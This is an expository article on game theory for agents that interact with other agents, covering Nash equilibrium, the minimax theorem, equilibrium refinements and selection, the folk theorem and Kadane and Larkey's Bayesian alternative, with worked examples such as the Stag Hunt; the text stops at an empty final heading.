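# How an AI agent should act among other agents: game-theoretic equilibrium, its critics and the alternatives

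## Why other agents make rational choice harder

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general formulation in 1944. Economists, philosophers and biologists have used it since, as have computer scientists working on software agents that trade, bid or play against one another. Its best-known idea is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is a combination of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. People still disagree about whether an agent should play its part in such an equilibrium. This section starts with an agent on its own, because the dispute does not arise there.

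### One agent in a fixed world

An agent on its own can choose by calculating the expected value of each action. It assigns each possible outcome a probability and a number for how much it values that outcome, then takes the action with the highest expected value. The numbers for how much it values outcomes are called payoffs, or utilities, and they are not the same as money. Most people would take a sure 999,999 in cash over an even chance of two million or nothing. If these figures were payoffs, the gamble would be the better choice by definition, because a payoff already includes the agent's attitude to risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of axioms (one rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A).

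The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives the example of Alice, who is deciding how to spend her evening and would like to run into Carol and avoid Bob. Bob goes to the club with probability 0.6 and otherwise to the cinema, while Carol goes to the club with probability 0.25. Given Alice's payoffs for each combination, her expected payoff is 51.75 at the club, 46.75 at the cinema and 50 at home, so she should go to the club. But suppose that Bob also wants to avoid Alice, and that Carol has a crush on Bob. The 0.6 is then no longer fixed, because where Bob goes depends on where he expects Alice to be. Alice can't calculate her expected payoffs without first working out what Bob expects her to do.

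Don Ross's *Game Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which this reasoning goes in a circle. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten people who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five who cross the third. If nobody is chasing him, he takes the safe bridge. But suppose an armed pursuer is on the far bank and will shoot him if she is waiting at the bridge he takes. She will surely expect him at the safe bridge, so he should risk the rocks. But she can follow that reasoning as well as he can, so perhaps he should risk the cobras. She can follow that too, and any good reason for him to pick a bridge is also a reason for her to wait there.

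Programs that learn face the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a program shifts towards whatever has earned it more reward, and the proofs that it will end up behaving well assume that its environment, including any other agents, follows fixed rules. Other learners break that assumption because their behaviour changes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that this can change a program's expected reward even when its own behaviour and the rules of the rest of the environment stay the same. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, conclude that a learner among other learners has to forecast what they will do, since data about their past behaviour go out of date. The others are also forecasting what it will do, which leads to the same regress as in the river bank example.

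Some philosophers deny that any of this calls for a new idea of rationality. Eric Pacuit and Olivier Roy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), quote Robert Stalnaker's view that the acts of other agents are, like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". On this view, Alice needs a probability for Bob's choice and then proceeds as before. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in the *Multiagent Systems* chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, advise instead that an agent should not treat other strategic agents as part of nature, because it can coordinate and negotiate with them. Stalnaker is right that the expected-payoff formula allows a probability over Bob's choices, but Alice still has to get that probability from somewhere. She could once have counted Bob's past evenings, but that count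 is a poor guide when Bob is thinking about Alice. It is also not always clear whether another agent is strategic. The usual test is whether it responds to beliefs about what others will do, but Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, found that a sharp boundary had been hard to draw.

### Three games

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's full plan of action. A pure strategy specifies one action, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several. The player's expected payoff from a mixed strategy is the average payoff weighted by those probabilities. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's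 strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

In the tables below, one player picks the row and the other the column. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately. Shoham and Leyton-Brown retell it with two people who share a network. Each person can run software that slows down when the network is congested (Cooperate) or software that does not (Defect).

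| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 5 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating with one. Against a defector, the player earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Cooperating is therefore a dominated action, meaning that some other strategy does better whatever the other player does. Neither player needs to predict the other's choice, and the only equilibrium is for both to defect, even though each would earn 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated. Defecting also guarantees each player at least 1, which is their security level, the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do.

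*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that with a single player, every reasonable standard of choice comes down to maximising that player's payoff. With two players, different standards can favour different outcomes. In this matrix, mutual cooperation gives both the largest total payoff (6) and the best result for whoever does worst. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Three of the four cells are Pareto optimal, and the exception is the equilibrium. Multiplying an agent's payoffs by a thousand doesn't change the preferences they describe, but multiplying only one player's payoffs can change which outcome has the largest total. Adding payoffs across players therefore requires a further assumption about how to compare them.

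The Stag Hunt has no dominated action. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag, Stag is the best response because it yields 4 and Hare yields 3. If the other goes for a hare, Hare is the best response because it yields 2 and Stag yields 0. (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are therefore both equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first.

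There is also a mixed equilibrium. A player will randomise only between actions that do equally well, so each hunter's probabilities must leave the other indifferent. Let p be the probability that the other hunter chooses Stag. Stag then earns 4p on average, and Hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. These are equal when p = 2/3. If both hunters choose Stag with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing. Each expects 8/3, or about 2.67, well short of 4, because four times in nine one hunts stag while the other hunts hare.

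The 2/3 is also the threshold for choosing Stag. Stag is the better choice for a hunter who thinks the other will choose it with a probability above 2/3, and Hare is better if the hunter thinks the probability is lower. Hare also guarantees a payoff of 2, which is the security level. "Play your part in an equilibrium" is incomplete advice because there are three equilibria and the hunters may have different ones in mind.

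In Matching Pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| Matching Pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in every cell the loser would rather have shown the other side. If the column player shows heads with probability p, the row player's expected payoff is 2p − 1 from heads and 1 − 2p from tails. These are equal when p = 1/2, and the same calculation for the column player's payoffs also gives 1/2. In the only equilibrium, both players therefore choose each side half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0. Zero is also each player's security level, whereas a player who always shows the same side can guarantee only −1.

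Some theorists take "playing" half heads and half tails literally, as when a penalty taker tries to be unpredictable. Others read the probabilities as describing what everyone else believes about the player, who may have definite plans.

The same method solves the fugitive's problem. If the pursuer wants him dead and does not care whether a bullet, a rock or a snake kills him, his equilibrium strategy is to take the safe bridge about 30 per cent of the time, the rocky one 33 per cent and the one with cobras, the most dangerous, 37 per cent. This gives him a chance of survival just under 60 per cent. The pursuer waits at the safe bridge about 40 per cent of the time and at the cobra bridge 26 per cent, which makes all three bridges equally good for him. He could not have arrived at this mix by treating her as one more hazard with a fixed frequency.

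### Conflict, common interest and repetition

Matching Pennies and the river crossing are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In common-payoff games, at the other extreme, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. For example, two drivers who meet on a road with no traffic rules do not care which side they use as long as they pick the same one, so their only difficulty is coordinating. In general-sum games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, the players' interests may partly agree and partly conflict.

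Shoham, Powers and Grenager observed in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006) that attempts to extend single-agent reinforcement learning to several agents had worked well in zero-sum and common-payoff games but less well in general-sum ones. Almost twenty years later, Meulemans and colleagues made the same distinction and called robust learning in mixed-motive settings an unsolved problem.

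Agents also meet more than once. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and a strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far. In a stochastic game, which is more general, the players' actions also affect which game they play next, possibly with some randomness. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning.

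In a repeated game, a dominated action can be the better choice. Shoham and colleagues give an example in which the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. Down earns the row player 2 against Left and 4 against Right, while Up earns 1 and 3, so Up is dominated. The column player does best with Left against Down and Right against Up. A row player who always chooses Down will therefore face Left and earn 2 a round. One who keeps choosing Up will earn 1 a round at first, but an attentive opponent may switch to Right, and the row player will then earn 3 a round. As Shoham and colleagues put it, an agent among learners cannot separate learning from teaching.

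### What a solution concept is for

A solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium, is a rule that picks out, for any game, the strategies or outcomes that count as rational or as expected. The same rule is often used both to recommend how to play and to predict how others will play, which causes difficulty because a recommendation is different from a prediction. *Non-Cooperative Games* (van Damme, 2014) describes conventional theory as asking how rational players *will* play, a question that combines the two.

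Shoham and colleagues found the same confusion in research on multi-agent learning. They distinguished five agendas that researchers had mostly left unstated and mixed up. With small changes, the list fits solution concepts in general.

| Agenda | Question | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | How can one calculate an equilibrium, or some other property of the game? | A correct answer at a tolerable cost |
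| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations actually behave? | A match with observed behaviour, usually in experiments |
| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another? | No player gains by switching to another rule |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should a designer of all the agents program them? | What the agents achieve together, weighed against the resources they use |
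| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent act to earn a high payoff? | Its payoff against a stated class of opponents |

In the agenda that Shoham and colleagues call "normative", for want of a better word, researchers apply the test for equilibrium to whole learning rules. They might ask whether two particular rules are best responses to each other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The label is misleading, because questions about how an agent ought to act belong to the two prescriptive agendas. Equilibrium matters less there than a newcomer might expect. A designer who controls every agent rarely needs it, because the agents are not free to depart from their program. For a single agent among strangers, reaching an equilibrium is not a goal in itself. Shoham and colleagues mention, for example, that the winners of Rock-Paper-Scissors championships never play the equilibrium strategy.

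Many disagreements about equilibrium are between people with different agendas. Experiments in which people cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma are evidence against mutual defection as a description of behavior, but they don't settle whether those people chose well. Two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3. That would be a decisive objection for a designer who programs both players, but it doesn't show a lone player, whose choice has no effect on the other's, how to do better than Defect. Methods also get used for more than one agenda. Fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions, began in 1951 as a way of calculating equilibria in zero-sum games, and later writers studied it as a model of learning. Shoham and Leyton-Brown think it is not particularly effective for calculation and clearly implausible as an account of how humans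 learn.

Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, criticised the list, replying that learning among several agents covers more than game theory can usefully frame. Sorting the questions also leaves some disagreement unresolved, because the non-cooperative question depends on the descriptive one. Whether advice to one agent is good depends on the agents it will meet, so the adviser needs some account of how they behave, and they may be taking advice too. For example, an adviser should tell one hunter to go for the stag only if the adviser is more than two-thirds sure that the other hunter will go for it too.

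## The case for playing your part in an equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so an adviser can give good advice without predicting the opponent's play. Equilibrium strategies in other games don't guarantee this, so their defenders have had to argue for them differently.

### Guaranteed payoffs in zero-sum games

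The *Game Theory* article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the following zero-sum game. The numbers are the row player's payoffs, and the column player's payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Centre | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Bottom | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The row player's worst result is 1 in Top, 5 in Centre and 3 in Bottom, so Centre guarantees at least 5. The column player wants the number to be low, and her worst result is 7 in Left, 5 in Middle and 10 in Right, so Middle guarantees that she loses no more than 5. Because both guarantees are 5, neither player can expect to do better against a competent opponent, and (Centre, Middle) is an equilibrium.

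In Matching Pennies there is a gap between the two guarantees unless the players may randomise. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies always close such a gap. Let u(s, t) be the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses the mixed strategy s and the column player uses t. Von Neumann's minimax theorem is that, in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions,

max over s of (min over t of u(s, t)) = min over t of (max over s of u(s, t)).

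The left side is the highest payoff the row player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff the column player can hold the row player to. The two are equal, and this amount is the value of the game. The equilibrium strategies in these games are exactly the strategies that secure the value (van Damme 2002, *Strategic Equilibrium*). A player can therefore announce an equilibrium strategy in advance without losing anything.

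A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but the players don't need to agree on which one to play. Let (s, t) and (s′, t′) both be equilibria, and let u be the row player's payoff. The column player wants u to be low and t is a best response to s, so u(s, t) ≤ u(s, t′). The row player wants u to be high and s′ is a best response to t′, so u(s, t′) ≤ u(s′, t′). Together these give u(s, t) ≤ u(s′, t′). Swapping the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality, so all these payoffs are equal. That means s does as well against t′ as s′ does, and t′ does as well against s as t does, so (s, t′) is an equilibrium too. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable.

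A player who relies on this guarantee can miss the chance to profit from an opponent's mistakes. Against someone who always shows heads in Matching Pennies, the equilibrium strategy earns 0 and showing heads earns 1. Where several strategies secure the value, a player can choose one that also profits from the opponent's mistakes. Van Damme credits Dresher with a procedure for doing so, but it doesn't help in Matching Pennies, where only one strategy secures the value.

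The guarantee doesn't hold in general-sum games. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who plays the mixed equilibrium, choosing Stag with probability 2/3, has an expected payoff of only 2/3 if the other hunter chooses Hare. Choosing Hare guarantees a payoff of 2.

### A theory of rational play that everyone knows

John Nash gave one argument for equilibrium in 1950 that covers every game. It has four premises:

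1. There is a correct theory of rational play, and it recommends one strategy to each player in each game.
2. Every player knows the theory and can use it to predict the others.
3. A rational player chooses a best response to that prediction.
4. Rational players who know the theory follow it.

The recommended strategies are therefore best responses to one another. Suppose a theory recommended Stag to one hunter and Hare to the other. The first hunter, knowing this, would choose Hare as well, contrary to the theory's recommendation.

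The argument is valid, but it relies heavily on the premise that the theory recommends a single strategy. Van Damme also considers theories that may give each player a set of acceptable actions. The largest sets that pass the same test contain the rationalizable actions, those that are best responses to some belief consistent with common knowledge that everyone is rational. In the Stag Hunt, both actions are rationalizable. If one hunter chooses Stag because she expects the other to choose Stag, and the other chooses Hare because he expects her to choose Hare, both have followed this looser theory, but they are not in equilibrium. *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games* (Hu and Kaneko, 2026) likewise traces the difference between the Nash and rationalizability theories to how each treats a player's predictions.

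Predicting the other players is also a problem. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, points out that a player in game theory must treat an opponent's acts like states of nature while recognising that the opponent is rational in the same sense, and he questions whether this is coherent. Even if it is, the game theorist Robert Aumann noted in 1987 that a player has reason to play their part only if they believe that the other will, and that belief requires a good deal of knowledge about the other player.

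The philosopher Mathias Risse examined the usual arguments for Nash equilibrium in 2000 and concluded that they fail or have very limited scope. One of his objections, quoted in Frahm's *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* (2016), is that "two agents transparent to each other could abandon an equilibrium" together. Equilibrium only rules out gains from changing strategy alone. Two players might leave it if both would profit and each would change on seeing that the other was about to.

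This is a good objection to settling for (Hare, Hare), since both hunters would gain by moving to (Stag, Stag), but that is also an equilibrium. Two defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma would also gain by both cooperating, but Risse's reasoning works there only if one player's choice depends on the other's. The orthodox reply is that separate players choose independently, so one player's switch to Cooperate doesn't make the other switch. Frahm answers that players who really know each other's strategies cannot be choosing independently. The orthodox reply seems right to most game theorists for two strangers in separate rooms, but it is less obviously right for agents that can inspect each other.

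A different problem with mixed strategies is that the actions in the mix do equally well, so a player has no reason to randomise in the required proportions. John Harsanyi answered that nobody needs to randomise. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player might have a slight private preference for one side, which varies from day to day and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. If each player follows that preference, the choice looks like the toss of a fair coin to the opponent, who can't observe the preference. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games every mixed equilibrium can arise in this way, as the limit of equilibria in which players have tiny private differences in payoff and never randomise.

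### Agreements that nobody wants to break

Suppose players can talk beforehand but nobody will enforce what they agree. A player who expects the others to keep the agreement will keep it too only if doing so is a best response. Any agreement that someone would gain by breaking alone should therefore collapse, and the agreements that can hold are the Nash equilibria. Catonini (2019), in *Self enforcing Agreements*, says this is well known for games in which everyone moves at once, but notes that Aumann disagreed.

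Risse argued that players could also keep an agreement that is not an equilibrium. His example is the following game, with names added for the actions.

| | Press | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| Yield | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

The players agree on (Yield, Yield). Either could get 4 instead of 3 by pressing while the other yields, so the agreement is not an equilibrium. But if both press, both get nothing, whereas yielding guarantees at least 2. Risse suggests that once both players notice this danger, they may prefer to keep their word.

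Whether they should depends on how much they trust each other. If the other player yields with probability q, pressing earns 4q on average and yielding earns 2 + q, so pressing is better when q is above 2/3. A player who is confident that the other will keep the agreement therefore has a reason to break it, and keeping it is rational only for a player who sees at least a one-in-three chance that the other will press. Two such players could both yield, as Risse says, but each would have underestimated the other. An equilibrium theorist can fairly reply that an agreement is unlikely to be stable if people keep it only while they doubt that others will.

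Aumann's objection is more damaging because it applies to an agreement that is an equilibrium. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), he argued that agreeing to play an equilibrium may give players no new reason to play it. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who intends to choose Stag wants the other to choose Stag. So does a hunter who intends to choose Hare, because Hare earns 3 against Stag and only 2 against Hare. A hunter with either intention would promise Stag if the promise had any chance of working, so the listener learns nothing from it about what the speaker will do.

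The economist Joseph Farrell accepted this reasoning for players who choose their action before their message, but thought it was less clear for players who speak before deciding. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later suspected that talk would still help a good deal. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested this in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* with 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Each volunteer played one of two games for ten rounds, against a different person each time. In half the sessions, players first sent each other a message about what they intended to do. In both games, a risky action paid 1,000 points if both players took it and nothing otherwise. Aumann's objection applies only to Game II, where a player taking the safe action still wants the other to take the risky one.

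| | Game I | Game II |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the safe action | 800 in every case | 700 if the other plays safe, 900 if not |
| Both took the risky action, no messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both took the risky action, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Joint promises of the risky action that both kept | 137 of 148 (93%) | 32 of 130 (25%) |

Players sent much the same messages in both games, but they broke their promises far more often in Game II. After both players in that game had promised the risky action, only about half of the individual choices were risky. At those odds, the risky action had an expected value of 500 points and the safe one 800, so the safe action was the better choice. The messages had some effect in Game II, contrary to the strictest reading of Aumann's argument. They also increased the share of rounds in which the players failed to reach either pure equilibrium, from 27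 to 47 per cent.

Clark and colleagues added a third game in which players had a positive incentive to be truthful, because each wanted the other to match their action. Players could therefore make believable agreements, and they usually kept them, but they promised the safe action about half the time and mostly settled on the worse equilibrium.

### Populations that have settled down

Nash's other argument, which he called "mass action", requires much less reasoning from the players. Many people play the same game repeatedly with changing partners, notice which actions work best and gradually adopt them. If the share of people choosing each action has stopped changing, every action in use must be a best response to what the population is doing, since people would otherwise still be switching. The population's behaviour is then an equilibrium. The forum post *Evolution and the Low Road to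 Nash* contrasts this route with the one that relies on highly rational players.

Mailath (1998) compares the evolutionary argument for equilibrium with the common claim that market forces drive out firms that fail to maximise profit, and asks whether such a justification works. A population can stop changing without being in equilibrium. For example, if everyone cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and people learn only by copying one another, everyone will keep cooperating because there is no defector to copy. The argument therefore works only if people also try unused actions from time to time. Some populations may never settle, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

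Occasional experiments also affect which equilibrium lasts. In the Stag Hunt, a population of stag hunters will switch to hunting hares once more than a third of its members have done so, while a population of hare hunters will switch once more than two-thirds are hunting stags. Chance is more likely to push the population over the lower threshold. Van Damme cites several models of this kind in which only (Hare, Hare) survives in the long run, even though everyone would prefer (Stag, Stag).

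The argument is sound guidance for someone joining a settled population, because they can observe what people do and choose the best response to it. It is little help to two strangers who will play an unfamiliar game once.

### Several equilibria

All three arguments leave open which equilibrium to play. In Risse's game, the row player prefers (Press, Yield) and the column player prefers (Yield, Press). If each plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both have followed the advice, but both press and get 0, which is less than either would get in any equilibrium.

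Games often have more than one equilibrium. According to van Damme, almost every game with k pure equilibria also has at least k − 1 mixed ones. *Rationality and Indeterminacy* describes much of the history of game theory as a series of attempts to deal with indeterminacy, including efforts to refine Nash equilibrium.

A refinement is an extra condition that rules out some equilibria. The best known, subgame perfection, comes from Reinhard Selten's work in 1965. Suppose a shopkeeper is deciding whether to open a store in a town where a chain already has one. If she stays out, she gets 1 and the chain gets 3. If she enters, the chain can share the market, which gives her 3 and the chain 1, or start a price war, which gives both 0. In one equilibrium, the chain plans to start a price war if she enters, and she stays out. But once she has entered, the chain does better by sharing, so the threat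 is not credible. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium by requiring the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played on its own, including parts they do not expect to reach. The only equilibrium that meets this condition is the one in which she enters and the chain shares the market.

Selten himself showed that this reasoning can lead to a conclusion that is hard to accept. Suppose the chain faces a different shopkeeper in each of 20 towns, one after another. In the last town it has no reputation left to protect, so it will share the market. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore cannot deter anyone, so the chain will share there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier town. Yet most people expect the chain to fight early on to frighten off later rivals, and Selten concluded that perfect rationality might have limited relevance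 to actual behaviour. Other theorists blamed the model, because if there is even a tiny chance that the chain prefers price wars, it can be rational for an ordinary chain to fight early and encourage that belief.

Selten's second refinement, from 1975, deals with mistakes. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they both choose A and 0 otherwise. (B, B) is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing alone. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose A by accident, A is the better choice. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in which players make every possible mistake with some small probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero. In this example, only (A, A) qualifies. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. Catonini doubts that accidents are the right model for broken agreements,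 since a player who leaves the agreed path has usually done so on purpose, which shows that they don't believe in the agreement.

These refinements remove equilibria that depend on empty threats or on players never making mistakes, but all three equilibria of the Stag Hunt pass both tests.

### Choosing one equilibrium

In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten proposed a theory that selects exactly one equilibrium in every game, using only the game's mathematical structure. If everyone knew and accepted such a theory, it would provide the single recommendation that Nash's first argument requires.

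They used two standards for comparing equilibria, which conflict in the Stag Hunt. (Stag, Stag) is payoff-dominant, because it gives both players 4 and (Hare, Hare) gives them 2. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from departing alone. A hunter who departs alone from (Stag, Stag) gets 3 instead of 4, and one who departs alone from (Hare, Hare) gets 0 instead of 2. The products are 1 × 1 and 2 × 2, so (Hare, Hare) is risk-dominant. Equivalently, Hare is the best response to a wider range of beliefs than Stag, since it is best whenever a hunter thinks the probability of the other choosing Stag is below two-thirds.

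Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance and so selected Stag. They acknowledged that discussion among the players might not lead them there, and that anyone who thinks payoff dominance essential has to build it into the concept of rationality. Van Damme did not find their arguments fully convincing. One reason for doubt is that a change in payoffs can alter which equilibrium is payoff-dominant without altering either hunter's best responses. If we subtract 3 from each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunter chooses Stag, (Stag, Stag) gives both players 1, while (Hare, Hare) still gives them 2 and becomes payoff-dominant. But each hunter's best response to any belief stays the same, because the subtraction applies whichever action that hunter takes. Payoff dominance is therefore irrelevant to a hunter who only best-responds to beliefs. Harsanyi later proposed a new theory and,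 as Clark and colleagues report, argued against simply assuming payoff dominance.

Hans Carlsson and van Damme found a more direct argument for Hare. Suppose two hare hunters get x each, a hare hunter gets x + 1 if the other chose Stag, and each hunter observes x with a very small error. Below 0, Stag is better whatever the other does, and above 3, Hare is. A hunter who observes a number just above 0 knows that the other may well have observed one below 0, which makes Stag the better choice there too. Repeating this reasoning extends the range where Stag is better upwards from 0, and the range where Hare is better downwards from 3, until they meet. At the meeting point a hunter thinks the other equally likely to choose either action, so Stag earns 2 on average and Hare earns x + 1/2, which are equal at x = 3/2. The original Stag Hunt has x = 2, which is above 3/2, so both hunters choose Hare,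 although both can be almost certain that they would do better with (Stag, Stag).

The two approaches can select different equilibria in larger games, and players who agree to use a selection theory can still disagree about which one. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) compares several selection theories on games with many hunters. Suppose hunting stag pays 1 only if all n players do it, while hunting hare always pays x. Van Damme reports that Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance favours Stag if (1 − x)^(n−1) is greater than x, whereas the argument from small errors favours it if x is less than 1/n. With two hunters, the boundary is x = 1/2 under both. With three hunters and x = 0.35, the first favours Stag and the second favours Hare.

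Game theorists also disagree about whether the history of a game should affect how the rest of it is played. Suppose one player can take 2 and end the game, leaving the other with nothing, or continue to a second stage with two pure equilibria. One pays the first player 3 and the second player 1, the other pays them 1 and 3, and failing to coordinate pays nothing. If the first player continues, the second can reason that nobody would give up 2 except in the hope of getting 3, and can play the equilibrium that pays the first player 3. Harsanyi and Selten rejected this inference. Their theory requires a symmetric game, such as this second stage, to have a symmetric solution however the players reached it. That leaves only the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 3/4 to each player, so the first player should take the 2. Van Damme considers both positions coherent and leaves readers to choose.

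### Repeated games and the folk theorem

Repeating a game greatly increases the number of equilibria. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section and both follow this rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Each round counts for δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1 and may represent impatience or the chance of another round. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5, then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more, so the rule is an equilibrium for sufficiently patient players.

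The folk theorem generalises this. If the players are patient enough, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium for any average payoffs they could achieve by some pattern of play, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff to which the others could hold them. With two players, this lowest payoff is the security level, by the minimax theorem. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits early versions to Aumann and Lloyd Shapley in 1976 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1979, and later ones to Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin in 1986.

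In the Prisoner's Dilemma the security level is 1, so very unequal arrangements can be equilibria. For example, the column player might cooperate in every round while the row player defects in every other round. The column player would average 1.5 and the row player 4. If either departs from the pattern, both defect from then on and get 1 a round, so patient players will keep to it. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

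Aumann sees this range as a strength. His Nobel lecture uses repeated games to explain altruism, loyalty, threats and revenge among players who only maximise their own payoffs. But as advice, "play your part in an equilibrium" rules out very little in a repeated game. It can also fail badly when players follow different equilibria. If one player follows the unequal pattern and the other expects cooperation in every round, the first planned defection looks like cheating and may set off permanent punishment.

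### How equilibrium theorists reply

Most defenders of equilibrium do not claim that it settles every choice. Bonanno (1991), in *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information*, describes the field's basic tenet as the claim that any rational solution to a game must be a Nash equilibrium. The consensus was that some equilibria are not rational solutions. On this view, equilibrium is a test that advice to all players must pass. Advice to cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma fails the test, because a player who expects the other to follow it can get a payoff of 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

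Defenders can also accept that payoffs do not always determine what players should do. For example, nothing in two drivers' payoffs favours the left or the right side of the road. Local custom, or some feature of the situation that both drivers notice, can settle which side they use, and equilibrium then explains why each has a reason to go along. The folk theorem similarly identifies which long-term arrangements self-interested players could sustain and how they would have to respond to someone who broke them.

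These replies are strongest when everyone gets the same advice, or when players know from settled practice what to expect. They are much less useful to a player who has evidence that the opponent is doing something else. Suppose an opponent in Matching Pennies shows heads 60 per cent of the time and is unlikely to change. A row player who always shows heads earns an average of 0.2 a round, while one who keeps to the equilibrium mix earns an average of zero.

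## The case for acting on your own beliefs about the others

If the row player in Matching Pennies knows that the opponent shows heads 60 per cent of the time, that forecast and the payoffs are enough to choose well. Bayesians think an agent should choose this way in every game, by assigning probabilities to what the other players will do and maximising its expected payoff. Game theorists call these probabilities a conjecture.

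### Kadane and Larkey's proposal

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that a player could assign probabilities to an adversary's strategies using the structure of the game and psychological information about the adversary. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) went much further. As Aumann and Dreze describe the proposal in *Assessing Strategic Risk* (2005), players should form a conjecture however they like and maximise their expected payoff against it, and theorists should give up equilibrium altogether.

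Several of game theory's standard distinctions then matter less. A player with a conjecture does the same calculation whether there is one opponent or nine, and whether or not the game is zero-sum. Kadane and Larkey thought the difference between single and repeated play became more important, presumably because earlier rounds are evidence about later ones. They left open how a player should arrive at the conjecture, but recommended cognitive psychology as a source of theories about how people actually decide. In philosophy, Spohn's *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982) took a similar view, close to Stalnaker's.

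Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued in reply in the same issue of *Management Science* that solution concepts describe rational action among players who expect each other to be rational, so rejecting them means "throwing away an important piece of information". For example, someone who knows that an opponent is rational can assign zero probability to the opponent's dominated actions without any record of past play. Harsanyi added that the theory can help even players who are not fully rational form reasonable expectations about one another.

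Kadane and Larkey answered in a one-page reply, and Harsanyi wrote a rejoinder. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, describes Kadane and Larkey's view that it is an empirical question whether the other players are rational and whether they think the player is rational. A player with evidence on these questions should use it, but no principle of Bayesian rationality requires a particular answer. Players who all follow this advice may therefore choose strategies that do not form a Nash equilibrium.

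In 1983, Roth's *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* reconsidered the dispute and brought in some empirical results. Rothkopf's *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, published the same year, drew on bidding theory and proposed models of competitors who respond partly to a rational analysis of their situation and partly to other things. Rothkopf's proposal seems a sensible compromise, since both sides agree that a player should choose the best response to a conjecture about what the others will do. They disagree about whether to start by assuming that the others are rational, and how much this matters depends on how much behaviour the assumption rules out.

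### How much rationality rules out

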